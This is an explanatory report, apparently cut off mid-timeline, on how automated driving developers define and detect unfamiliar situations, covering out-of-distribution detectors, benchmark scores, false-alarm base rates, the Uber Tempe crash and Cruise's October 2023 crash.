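# How automated driving developers detect and learn from unanticipated situations, and whether the evidence supports their claims

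## What counts as an unknown situation, and how developers say they learn from it

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within set limits, without human supervision. Robotaxis, the driverless taxis now working in several American cities, use one. Driver assistance, by contrast, steers and brakes while a human watches the road and remains responsible. Both rely heavily on models that engineers train on recorded driving, so their behaviour depends on what the recordings contain.

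Automated vehicles keep encountering situations that are missing from recorded driving data. Developers say that their systems recognise situations they were not prepared for and respond safely, and that the whole fleet then improves because engineers record, analyse and fix each problem. Testing that claim requires some agreement on what counts as an unknown situation, which the industry's usual term, "edge case", does not provide.

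### Four meanings of "edge case"

Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) found no unified definition of "edge case" in the research they surveyed for *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*. Some writers require the situation to be rare. Others include anything new to the road, even if it soon becomes common, as the electric scooter did.

By an unknown situation, machine-learning researchers usually mean an input unlike the training data, which they call out-of-distribution (OOD). *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) gives a formal definition of a near-synonym, "corner case". A new sensor reading x with correct label y is a corner case if and only if P_D(x, y) ≈ 0, meaning that, judging by the training set D, the pair has almost no chance of occurring. The novelty may lie in the label, as with an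 aeroplane in a street scene, or in the whole image, as when fog covers familiar cars and the training set holds only clear weather. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman gives an example from his team's work on self-driving safety. An early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones.

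A rare situation is different, since engineers may have looked for it and added it to the data, though more often they have not. Koopman compares the problem to learning lottery odds from a million tickets, which will almost certainly not include the grand prize, even though that prize matters most. His road example is dry pavement made slippery by spilled oil or sand. Such events form a "long tail" of very many kinds that are each rare but together common enough to matter. If, to use invented figures, 100,000 kinds exist and each occurs once in ten billion miles, a fleet would meet one of them every 100,000 miles on average. Fixing a thousand kinds would remove one per cent of those encounters.

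Developers also set an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which a system should work, and a situation can fall outside it. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives Uber's limits for the cars it tested in Tempe, Arizona, which excluded highways, speeds above 45 mph, heavy rain and accumulated snow. A snow-covered street was therefore outside the ODD, whether or not the models had been trained on snow. The software enforced only part of the ODD. It would not engage off a mapped route, but the human operator had to judge the weather.

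The fourth meaning, an ordinary situation that the software mishandles, causes most of the arguments. A stopped school bus is a routine sight on American streets, and the NTSB mentions it as an example of the outside events that Uber's operators could flag for engineers. Calling it an edge case sounds like an excuse, and Koopman complains that companies do use the term to deflect embarrassing news. He still defends using it for events that are common on the road but have too few examples in the training data, because they are at the edge of what the model has learned.

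Such gaps are easy to overlook when they involve combinations of familiar objects. A training set can contain many buses, children and stop signs but few examples of the arrangements that determine the correct behaviour. For instance, drivers must stay stopped for the stop sign on a bus only when it is extended. Similarly, a crossing guard's paddle applies when the guard holds it out, but not when it hangs at the guard's side.

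Koopman goes further and argues that, equipment defects aside, any mistake by an automated vehicle shows by definition that it met an edge case. Under this definition, a company can no longer excuse a mistake by saying the situation was rare. But the term becomes circular, because an edge case identified by an error can't also explain that error. The definition also assumes that every mistake comes from missing training, when some come from rules that people wrote. Schmidt and colleagues propose a definition that would at least let someone check the data and find that a failure was *not* an edge case. They object to an earlier scheme that labelled a traffic jam an anomaly, even though some systems already on sale drive themselves only in traffic jams.

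### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, addresses hazards that can arise even when nothing in the system is broken (ISO, 2022). They occur when some feature of the scene, called the triggering condition, exposes an insufficiency in the system's specification or performance. The draft standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2021), includes the example of a gap in the specification for uncommon road signs.

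*What is SOTIF*, an introduction by the software vendor Ansys, explains that the standard classifies scenarios as safe or unsafe and as known or unknown. The examples given for these categories are illustrative.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car ahead brakes for a red light, and the developer has tested the response. | Snow hides the lane markings, and the developer has found that the system cannot cope. |
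| Unknown | A carnival float stands at the kerb. Nobody tested for one, and the car passes it like a parked lorry. | An unusual road sign, absent from the specification, leads the car into a wrong turn. |

The 2021 draft calls known hazardous scenarios "Area 2" and unknown hazardous ones "Area 3". Discovering a scenario moves it from Area 3 to Area 2 but leaves it just as dangerous. Only fixing the system makes the scenario safe, though a developer can also restrict the ODD so that the car should no longer encounter it. Scenarios can also move the other way when a software update breaks something that used to work or when the road changes.

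Nobody can count the scenarios in the unknown unsafe cell, so developers can only argue about how likely a car is to meet one. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from ASAM, which develops technical standards for vehicle testing, sets the goal as safe behaviour in known scenarios and a sufficiently low chance of meeting further unsafe ones. "Known" refers to what the developer knows, so it can include a hazard that engineers have documented in detail but the software on the road cannot recognise.

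### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo under software control, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crossing. According to the NTSB, radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. At 5.2 seconds the lidar, a laser scanner, registered an unknown object. The software then switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other", changed to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, and never classified her as a pedestrian.

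The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's classification. Each time it reclassified a woman walking steadily across the road, it treated her as a new object with no history and predicted that she would stand still or travel along the neighbouring lane. Its designers had also programmed it to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could have inferred that goal from her movement only if it had classified her correctly and consistently.

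The software detected that the pedestrian was in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact. It was designed to then suppress braking for one second to guard against false alarms. After that second, the design ruled out hard braking because it could no longer prevent the collision. The car hit her at 39 mph. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

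Little about this situation was unknown. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators had encountered people crossing mid-block, and the operators' training covered jaywalkers. Under ISO 21448, the missing goal was an insufficiency of specification, which more recordings of pedestrians would not have corrected.

### The learning loop

Developers say they respond to such failures in a cycle. In its usual form, cars supply recordings, engineers use them to produce a new version of the driving software, and the fleet receives it. The cars do not rewrite their own driving software on the road.

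The cycle begins with a trigger that marks a few seconds of driving as worth keeping, such as hard braking, a human takeover, a passenger's complaint, or a detector's estimate that the input is unfamiliar. A confident mistake may set off none of these, and Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in the cases it has not learned. People can also flag events if they have enough attention to spare. Uber originally put a second employee in each car to annotate unusual events on a laptop. In autumn 2017 it gave that job to the driver too, with a tablet for tagging events, which allowed it to run more cars.

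The software then uploads only selected clips, because cars record far more than a company can conveniently transmit. A clip can leave out what caused the problem. If a car stops on a closed road and the clip covers only the last ten seconds, the engineers will not see the "road closed" sign the car passed a quarter of a mile back.

People or programs then label what the clip contains. Koopman describes two scenes that would both fit the coarse label "person, pole, stop sign". In one, a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, and the car should stop and then go. In the other, a road worker holds a portable sign, and the car should wait until the worker turns it to "slow".

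Diagnosis identifies which part of the system failed. Rahmani and colleagues separate faults of perception from faults of planning and control, because each needs work on a different module. Developers who stop at the first fault they find may miss others. After the Tempe crash, improving only the classifier would have left the discarded tracking history and the suppressed braking in place.

Developers may respond by adding training data, adding a rule or narrowing the operational design domain (ODD). Adding data is the standard remedy, but it may not work. Koopman speculates that the difficulty lies in end-to-end learning, in which one large model turns sensor input into driving decisions. He thinks such a model makes sophisticated behaviour easier to obtain but bad habits harder to train away.

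Before releasing a software change, engineers rerun old scenarios to catch regressions, which are faults that the change has introduced or brought back. After the Tempe crash, Uber replayed the accident with software from September 2018. It told the NTSB that the new version would have recognised the pedestrian at about 88 metres and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is a good result, but it covers only one case, which the engineers already knew about. Uber had also removed the one-second suppression and reported no rise in false alarms. But its cars were by then driving at no more than 25 mph, so the report doesn't show whether false alarms would rise at about 45 mph, the speed at which the car in Tempe had approached.

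A staged release sends the new version to a few cars or a small area first. Uber, for example, restarted testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with two people in each car. Small stages limit the harm from a bad update, but they also reveal little about rare events because the cars drive few miles. If a fault occurs once per million miles on average, the chance that it never occurs in a 100,000-mile trial is e^(−0.1), or about 90 per cent.

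Monitoring feeds experience on the road back into development, but developers can be tempted to count only crashes. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had logged 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and in none did the test car strike a pedestrian. Nothing in the log pointed to the missing goal, but the operators' ordinary encounters with jaywalkers could have revealed it. Koopman argues that "getting lucky doesn't scale" and wants companies to treat a dangerous event as a safety problem even when it causes no harm.

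### Five questions for any case

A claim that a fleet learns from surprises contains five separate claims, and a developer can be right about some and wrong about others.

Detection means that the system registered the situation as one it could not handle. Time-stamped logs of classifications, confidence values and requests for help would show whether it did. A statement that the car "detected" something is too vague, because a system can detect an object before it recognises an emergency. Uber's software detected an object 5.6 seconds before impact but recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before.

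To judge whether the car's response lowered the risk, reviewers need its speed, braking and position, along with video of the traffic around it, because stopping in a live lane can create a new hazard. If the car relies on remote assistance, in which a distant person advises it, they also need the messages and their timing. Koopman thinks robotaxis cannot yet do without such helpers outside very narrow limits. For the help to work, he says, the car must ask in time, and the helper must understand the scene, which can take tens of seconds, and have the means to resolve it. The car will also miss some of the helper's errors. For example, if the software asks what colour a traffic light is, it has no way to correct a wrong answer.

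The dates of events show who discovered a problem first. The developer's learning process worked as claimed if its own search through fleet data flagged the fault before any crash, complaint or regulator's letter, but not if a school district or the police found it first, however quickly the fix followed.

A release note proves that the software changed, but not that the fix worked. Better evidence is the number of later encounters with the same situation at comparable speeds, and how many of them were failures. The number of encounters has to be large, because after n encounters without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. For 300 encounters, that is one failure in every hundred.

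A fix transfers if it also works in similar situations without breaking something else. Showing this requires varied tests and a check on behaviour that was sound before. After the Tempe crash, Volvo ran varied tests of this kind on the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's walk, with different speeds and angles. The braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

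## Detectors for unfamiliar inputs and how they perform in tests

Before a car can respond to a situation it was not prepared for, an onboard system has to detect that the situation is unusual. Researchers have built many detectors to do this. A detector scores how unfamiliar each input looks and flags it as out-of-distribution (OOD) if the score passes a threshold. A detector that runs while the car drives is a runtime monitor, which is software that checks whether another component can be trusted at that moment. Engineers can also run detectors later on recordings to find unusual clips.

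An input can cause trouble for reasons other than novelty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) surveys how detectors can support a safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. Its example is a traffic-sign reader built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the reader's ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images. The model may also fail to learn a sign because of the training settings engineers chose. A detector that only compares inputs with the training data would probably miss that last problem, since the sign is in the data.

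### How detectors compute their scores

The simplest detector uses the confidence of the model it monitors. A classifier computes a number z_k, called a logit, for each class k that it knows. The softmax function converts these numbers into values that add up to one:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The detector's score is 1 − max_k p_k, where p_k is the value the classifier gives to class k, so an input looks unfamiliar when no class gets a high value. Many driving systems classify every pixel of an image, and applying the formula to each pixel produces a map of areas that look unfamiliar. The detector can miss unfamiliar objects because they can get high values too, which is the overconfidence that Koopman warns of.

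Softmax also discards information, because it depends only on the differences between logits. The logits (5, 1, 0) and (2, −2, −3) both give a top value of 0.976, although every number in the second set is lower. The energy score keeps this difference. It is one of the methods that Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, compared:

E = −log Σ_k e^(z_k)

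The energy is about −5.0 for the first set and −2.0 for the second, and a higher energy suggests a less familiar input. Energy helps detect unfamiliar inputs only if they produce weaker logits.

Other detectors use the network's features, the internal numbers from which it computes its answer. For each known class c, engineers fit a bell-shaped distribution to the features h of the training examples, with mean μ_c and covariance matrix S_c. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new input from that class is

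d² = (h − μ_c)ᵀ S_c⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The covariance matrix adjusts for how much the features normally vary. A shift of four units counts as a distance of four in a direction where the standard deviation is one, but as a distance of one where it is four. The input is suspicious if it is far from every class.

An ensemble consists of several models trained for the same task. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained each model on a different random sample of the same driving demonstrations. Given a sensor reading x, model k rates how likely an expert would be to drive a path y, written q_k(y | x). Their measure of unfamiliarity is the variance of these ratings across the models:

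u(y) = Var_k [log q_k(y | x)]

The models tend to agree on scenes that the demonstrations cover well and to differ elsewhere. But models with the same gap in their training can make the same mistake, so agreement does not guarantee that they are correct.

Reconstruction methods rebuild the image x from the network's prediction of what it contains. If the network labels a sofa as road, the rebuilt image x̂ shows bare asphalt where the sofa should be. A basic score is the squared difference ‖x − x̂‖². These methods need no examples of strange objects, but complex or repetitive textures can trigger false alarms, according to *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026).

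The most recent detectors use vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn to match pictures with text. The model represents an image region as a vector v and the description of each known class as a vector t_k. In the simplest version, the score is 1 − max_k cos(v, t_k), which is high when no description fits the region. Developers can add descriptions of objects that do not belong on a road, but they have to think of suitable ones in advance.

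### What the scores on a benchmark mean

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen novel input higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50 per cent and perfect separation gives 100. The false-positive rate at 95 per cent detection, or FPR95, is the share of normal inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of novel inputs. This measure is closer to what an engineer has to decide.

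A detector can have a high AUROC and still have a troublesome FPR95. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) reports an AUROC of 97.28 per cent for its detector on one set of road images, but an FPR95 of 11.58 per cent on the same images. Its comparison also uses average precision (AP), which summarises, across all thresholds, the share of flagged pixels that are truly anomalous. Unlike AUROC and FPR95, AP depends on how common anomalies are in the test.

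### Results on road images

The field relies mainly on two benchmarks, Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan. Fishyscapes includes Lost and Found, a set with small objects on real roads. SegmentMeIfYouCan has one track for anomalies in general and another for obstacles on the road, and entrants don't see the correct answers. The figures below come from a comparison by Mu and colleagues, who developed LARAD. Each cell gives AP, then FPR95, as percentages calculated over pixels.

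| Detector | SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | Fishyscapes Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL (2022) | 49.10 / 40.80 | 5.00 / 12.70 | not listed |
| UNO (2024) | 96.33 / 1.98 | 93.20 / 0.20 | 74.80 / 2.70 |
| MultiShiftSeg (2024) | 91.92 / 4.90 | 95.29 / 0.07 | not listed |
| PixOOD (2026) | 68.88 / 54.33 | 88.90 / 0.30 | 93.55 / 0.54 |
| LARAD (2026) | 96.59 / 2.51 | 90.61 / 0.07 | 77.81 / 11.58 |

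Detectors have improved greatly since 2022, but none leads on every benchmark. PixOOD has by far the best result on Lost and Found but the worst FPR95 in the table on the anomaly track, where it flags more than half of the normal pixels. LARAD leads that track on AP but does much worse on Lost and Found. Mu and colleagues, who developed LARAD, attribute this to its reliance on scene layout, which makes it less sensitive to tiny, isolated obstacles. A developer who relied on one benchmark could easily choose the wrong detector for another kind of road.

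The benchmarks are also easier than driving because they usually count only pixels on the road and pavement, and ignore the sky, buildings and vegetation. De Martino and colleagues tested PixOOD with and without this restriction. PixOOD compares each small patch of an image with 1,000 typical patches from every known class and flags patches that don't fit any class. Their version used a smaller image-processing network than the original, and they ran it on 1,203 Lost and Found images. With the restriction, FPR95 was 1.81 per cent and AP was 87.46 per cent. Over the whole image, FPR95 rose to 70.49 per cent and AP fell to 0.20 per cent. A second version of the network did little better, with a whole-image FPR95 of 62.11 per cent.

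The low published false-alarm rates depend on discarding alarms outside the road, such as one triggered by a strange cloud. This step can fail if the car misidentifies the road, and it can also discard warnings of hazards that begin elsewhere, such as a horse about to leave a field.

Speed used to be another obstacle. The unmodified scoring software handled about four images a second on an embedded computer of the kind used in vehicles, and de Martino and colleagues wanted 25. They reached 75 by optimising the calculations and moving them all to the graphics processor. But they did so with images shrunk to 640 pixels across, whereas the accuracy figures for roads come from images 2,048 pixels wide. In their railway tests, the version that reached 75 images a second had an FPR95 of 37.43 per cent at the smaller size, compared with 30.07 per cent at the highest resolution they tried. The study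 therefore shows that the method can run fast enough, but not that it stays as accurate on roads at that speed.

Detectors that use language have made large gains over the methods they build on. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure close to AP, rose from 46.0 to 69.5 per cent on Lost and Found. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an AP of 75.01 per cent with added prompts for OOD objects, using a method that needs no retraining. Both results are well below PixOOD's 93.55. Mu and colleagues think such models contain a lot of information about objects but have no explicit way to represent where an object belongs.

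### A test of driving decisions

A score for each pixel doesn't determine where a car should go. Filos and colleagues tested whether disagreement within an ensemble could help with that decision. They trained driving models in one town of the CARLA driving simulator, then tested them in places with roundabouts, hills and oddly angled turns, none of which occurred in that town. Two earlier methods had almost perfect results on a standard CARLA test, which allows training on the same kinds of scenario it tests, but on the new roundabouts they completed only 8 and 20 per cent of their runs without an infraction.

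The new planner scored each path by the lowest rating that any model in the ensemble gave it, then chose the path with the highest score. If one model rates a path highly but the path would end in a crash, a bad rating from another model can lead the planner to reject it for one that every model rates as acceptable. The planner completed 42 per cent of the roundabout runs. On hills it completed 87.5 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for the stronger of the two earlier methods.

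The detection test used 50 scenes per method in which the car crashed, and measured the uncertainty four seconds before each crash. Disagreement within the ensemble was a useful warning, but the score the single model assigned to its path was not. Four seconds can be enough time to brake. Recognising an unfamiliar road was still easier than driving on it, since the planner failed on more than half of the roundabout runs.

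Filos and colleagues also let the car request a demonstration from the simulator's autopilot when disagreement passed a threshold. The models learned from these demonstrations during the drive, and success rates rose with the number of demonstrations. This method differs from the usual learning loop and shares a known weakness of learning while driving. New lessons can overwrite old ones, so a car that learns to handle roundabouts could get worse at something it used to do well.

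### Why nearly familiar inputs are harder to flag

Detectors work best when an input looks nothing like the training data. *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles Through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring* (Chen and Wang, 2025) describes a monitor that measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, which were simulated street scenes. The monitor easily picked out unrelated pictures of animals, but these had no street in them, which makes them an easy case that a car's cameras will rarely produce. Across the whole test, object detection tended to get worse as the distance grew.

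A simple model shows how quickly the task gets harder. Suppose that the scores of normal inputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, and that the scores of novel inputs follow the same curve shifted upwards by d. To catch 95 per cent of the novel inputs, the threshold must be at d − 1.645, so that

FPR95 = Φ(1.645 − d)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If d is 4, the detector wrongly flags about 0.9 per cent of normal inputs. If d is 1, it flags about 74 per cent of them. Moving the threshold cannot solve this, because fewer false alarms then mean more misses. The only remedy is a score that separates the two groups better.

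Such a score is hard to find because networks keep mainly the information that their training task requires. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs that is then shown a fox. A fox shares many features with a dog, and the training did not require the classifier to tell them apart. The classifier may therefore represent the fox much like a dog, in which case a detector based on distance or confidence would not flag it.

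On the road, the difficulty is often a familiar object in an unusual place. A traffic cone in the middle of a lane is dangerous, though it looks the same as a harmless one on the verge. Mu and colleagues argue that many detectors have learned to detect unusual textures, because researchers trained them on street scenes with foreign objects pasted in. Mu and colleagues instead moved objects already present in street scenes onto the road, producing more than 6,000 training images. Adding these images raised their detector's AP from 92.08 to 94.13 per cent on RoadAnomaly, another benchmark. The detector still raised false alarms at a carriage and at distant mountains, because neither their appearance nor their place in the scene had occurred in its training.

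A misplaced cone at least appears in the wrong location. With a crossing guard's paddle, the difference is how the guard holds it, and the paddle may be in almost the same place in the image either way. Schmidt and colleagues point out that even a known object in an unusual location resembles an unknown one only if the model is sensitive to location.

Gradual changes pose a different problem because there may be no clear boundary to detect. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of small photographs in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7 per cent to 80.4, then 55.2 and finally 37.9. An engineer could call the images out-of-distribution (OOD) after any of these steps. Engineers face the same choice with dusk, drizzle and thin fog, where an early alarm would disable a driving system that still works most of the time.

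### False alarms and the base rate

Even an excellent detector can produce mostly false alarms if novel situations are rare enough. Suppose one second of driving in 100,000 is novel. A monitor checks the scene once a second, catches 95 per cent of novel seconds and wrongly flags 5 per cent of normal ones. In a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days of continuous driving, it will catch about 9.5 of the ten novel seconds and raise about 50,000 false alarms, or one every 20 seconds.

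The chance that any given alarm is genuine follows from Bayes' rule:

P(novel | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.00001) / (0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.00019

That is about one in 5,300. The false-positive rate would have to fall to roughly one in 100,000 for half of the alarms to be genuine. The best rates in the table above can't be used directly here because they count pixels, and a single bad patch could trigger an alarm for the whole image. But even if the best monitor wrongly flagged only 0.07 per cent of seconds, it would raise about 700 false alarms in the same million seconds, compared with fewer than ten genuine alarms.

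One way to reduce false alarms is to combine evidence over time. If the monitor sounds an alarm only after flagging three seconds in a row, and its errors are independent from one second to the next, the false-positive rate falls from 5 per cent to 0.0125 per cent (0.05³), or about one false alarm every two and a quarter hours. The chance of catching a novel situation that lasts three seconds falls only to 86 per cent.

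The errors are unlikely to be independent, though. A shiny wet road that causes an error in one second will probably cause another in the next, so the real improvement would be smaller. A car at 45 mph also travels about 40 metres during the two extra seconds. Another approach is to look for contradictions between successive predictions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns aircraft landing by camera, mentions a monitor that looks for labels that flip and objects that vanish. Such a monitor could have detected the pedestrian's changing labels in Tempe.

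Another way to deal with false alarms is to make the car's response mild. A false alarm does less harm if the car slows slightly or leaves more space than if it stops in traffic. The cautious planner of Filos and colleagues needs no alarm, because disagreement between its models affects every choice of path. But a car that slowed every 20 seconds would annoy its passengers and might surprise the driver behind. Engineers under pressure to reduce false alarms may then weaken the response. Uber suppressed braking in Tempe to reduce false alarms.

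Choosing the threshold is therefore a safety decision, and the thesis *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* by Henriksson (2023) offers a way to make it explicit. As the threshold becomes stricter, the system accepts fewer inputs but should make fewer errors on those it does accept. Plotting the error rate against the share of inputs accepted shows how much availability is lost for each gain in safety. For road use, the evaluation also needs to cover what happens after the system rejects an input, because a car at speed still has to be controlled.

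The third reply is to use the detector offline, where a false alarm wastes only storage and time. In the example, engineers could keep only the flagged 5 per cent of the recording, which would cut 278 hours of video to about 14 and retain 95 per cent of the novel moments. A monitor that would be intolerable as an alarm can therefore work well as a filter for the learning loop. Schmidt and colleagues suggest adding such samples to the training data. Under their definition, the samples then no longer count as corner cases, even if the model still mishandles them. The filter is also biased, because the familiar-looking scenes it misses will never reach the engineers by this route.

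### Should a monitor look for novelty or for errors?

Guérin and colleagues argue that the whole field has been evaluating monitors against the wrong target. A car is in danger when its model makes a mistake, and novelty matters only if it leads to one. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it gives the correct answer Ω(x):

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

An ideal monitor accepts every input that the model handles correctly and rejects all others. A novelty detector also rejects unfamiliar inputs that the model would have handled well, which makes the system less available. It also accepts familiar inputs that the model gets wrong, which is the dangerous error.

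The researchers then tested how much a perfect novelty detector would help. They could easily simulate one because they knew which images came from outside the training distribution. The tests covered 54 combinations of classifiers and unfamiliar images, which included new kinds of object, altered images such as blurred ones, and images doctored to fool the model. On new kinds of object, the perfect detector still missed more than 7 per cent of the classifier's errors in most tests. It did worse on altered and doctored images. The ranking of six real monitors also changed depending on whether the researchers scored them on detecting novelty or detecting errors, so the monitor that scores best on a novelty benchmark may not be the best at preventing mistakes.

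These experiments used small photographs of objects and house numbers, so their percentages are a poor guide to performance in cars. The gap could be much wider in driving, because novel inputs are far rarer on the road than in these tests. As an invented example, suppose that ten of every million seconds of driving are novel and the car errs in all ten. If it also errs in one of every 10,000 familiar seconds, that adds about 100 errors. A perfect novelty detector would catch only 10 of the 110 errors, or about 9 per cent. The Tempe crash fits this pattern of errors in familiar situations, since Uber's cars had often encountered people crossing away from a crosswalk.

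Some people who work on monitors support the argument. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose alarm thresholds, targets model errors and notes that a model usually gets some examples wrong even in its training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* calls novelty detection at best a rough proxy for finding errors.

A monitor designed to catch errors must still infer them from signs such as low confidence or unusual features, because nobody supplies the correct answer during a drive. Guérin and colleagues accept this, and their proposal mainly changes how researchers train and evaluate monitors. For instance, when they removed images that the classifier got wrong from one monitor's training examples of normal input, the share of errors it caught rose from 75 to 77 per cent, with hardly any loss of precision. They also recommend including unfamiliar images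 in the tests, but evaluation requires labelled examples, so the tests can cover only situations that testers have thought of.

A new version of the driving software will make different mistakes, so a monitor that worked well with the old version may not suit the new one. A developer that updates its fleet often would have to retest the monitor with each update or risk it catching fewer errors.

A newer approach checks whether the model has a sound basis for its answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a monitor for aircraft that first identifies the internal features the model relies on. If these are absent for an image, the monitor discards the prediction, even when the image looks normal and the output seems confident. In a car, an equivalent monitor might reject the conclusion that a school bus is moving off if nothing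 in the model's internal state represents the bus's stop sign. That would address familiar but dangerous cases better than a test for novelty. However, a landing system has one narrow task, and a car's model would have far more features to identify.

### What developers disclose

Published work from people connected with carmakers mostly concerns prototypes. Schmidt and colleagues, whose lead author works for both BMW and a university, propose combining a detector for unknown objects with one for changes that affect the whole image, such as fog. They present this as a direction for research and leave the concrete implementation open. Chen and Wang wrote their thesis under the supervision of an engineer at Volvo Cars, but tested their monitor only in simulation. Neither project describes a detector in a car on sale, so there is no evidence from either of how often one raises false alarms there.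 Tesla's check for degraded camera vision, which a US regulator has investigated, concerns how clear the camera's view is, not whether the model has learned to recognize what is in it.

An outsider judging a claim that a deployed car recognises unfamiliar situations would need to know how often its detector raises an alarm per hour of driving and what the car does in response. The most useful figure would be the share of the system's confirmed errors that the detector had flagged beforehand, including errors in ordinary scenes. A benchmark score cannot replace these figures, because it measures how a different model performs on selected images. The public can see how the software in Uber's test car changed its classifications from second to second, but only because the NTSB investigated the car's fatal crash.

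## Cruise: a self-learning pipeline and the crash of October 2023

A developer can also look for surprises without a novelty detector, by comparing what its software predicted with what happened next. In 2020 Cruise, a San Francisco robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) controlled, announced a "Continuous Learning Machine" that compared the predicted movements of other road users with their actual movements and used the errors to retrain the prediction models. VentureBeat (2020) reported Cruise's claim that the system labelled and mined training data automatically. The system was meant to help the cars predict whether a bicycle would swerve into traffic or a child would run into the street.

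### Labels without human work

To train software to recognise cyclists, people usually have to mark cyclists in thousands of images. Training it to predict where a cyclist will go needs no such work, because the car's own sensors record the answer a few seconds later. Researchers call this self-supervised learning. If ŷ_t is the position that the model predicted for a road user at step t, and y_t is the position that the sensors later recorded, a common measure of the error over T steps is

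e = (1/T) Σ_t ‖ŷ_t − y_t‖

Suppose the model predicts that a car will continue straight, but the car makes a U-turn. After one, two and three seconds, the car is 3.6, 11.7 and 23.8 metres from its predicted position. The average error is 13 metres, which is large enough for a program to save the clip and add it to the training data, with the car's actual path as the label.

According to the abstract of a Cruise talk at MLconf, a machine-learning conference, the rule that cars follow their lanes is right most of the time, and the difficulty lies in U-turns, swerving bicycles and unexpected jaywalkers, which cars rarely encounter. Choosing clips by their error gives the model more of these events to learn from than choosing at random would.

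Cruise's software still made prediction errors on the road of the kind that the Continuous Learning Machine was meant to collect. In April 2023 Cruise issued a software recall, a formal notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, that software contains a safety defect. The software could mispredict the movement of articulated vehicles, and Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 300 vehicles. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on the same fault states that no "other" collisions had resulted from it, so the fault had caused at least one collision.

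Some surprises produce no prediction error. If the model correctly predicts that a cyclist will keep going and the car then pulls out in front of her, the loop has nothing to collect. The same is true when the car follows a badly designed rule or a faulty map. Comparing a prediction with what happened also requires a record of where the other person went, so it fails when the software loses track of them. That is especially likely after a collision, when the person may be too close to the car for its sensors to detect. A fleet also has very few recordings of such moments.

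### The crash of 2 October 2023

The main evidence about the crash comes from a regulatory filing by Cruise (2024). It contains a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise hired both firms, and Exponent relied on data that Cruise provided.

At about 9.29 p.m. a pedestrian entered a crosswalk in central San Francisco against the signal. She crossed the lane of an approaching Cruise car, which had no one inside, and paused in the next lane, where a Nissan with a human driver struck her. Times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

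| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 21.7 mph without braking. The Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane. |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering. |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at about 18.6 mph. |
| +1.78 | The car stops for less than a tenth of a second. |
| +1.83 | It starts moving again, with the pedestrian underneath. |
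| +5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop. |
| +8.8 | The car comes to rest about 20 feet (6 metres) further on, having reached 7.7 mph. |

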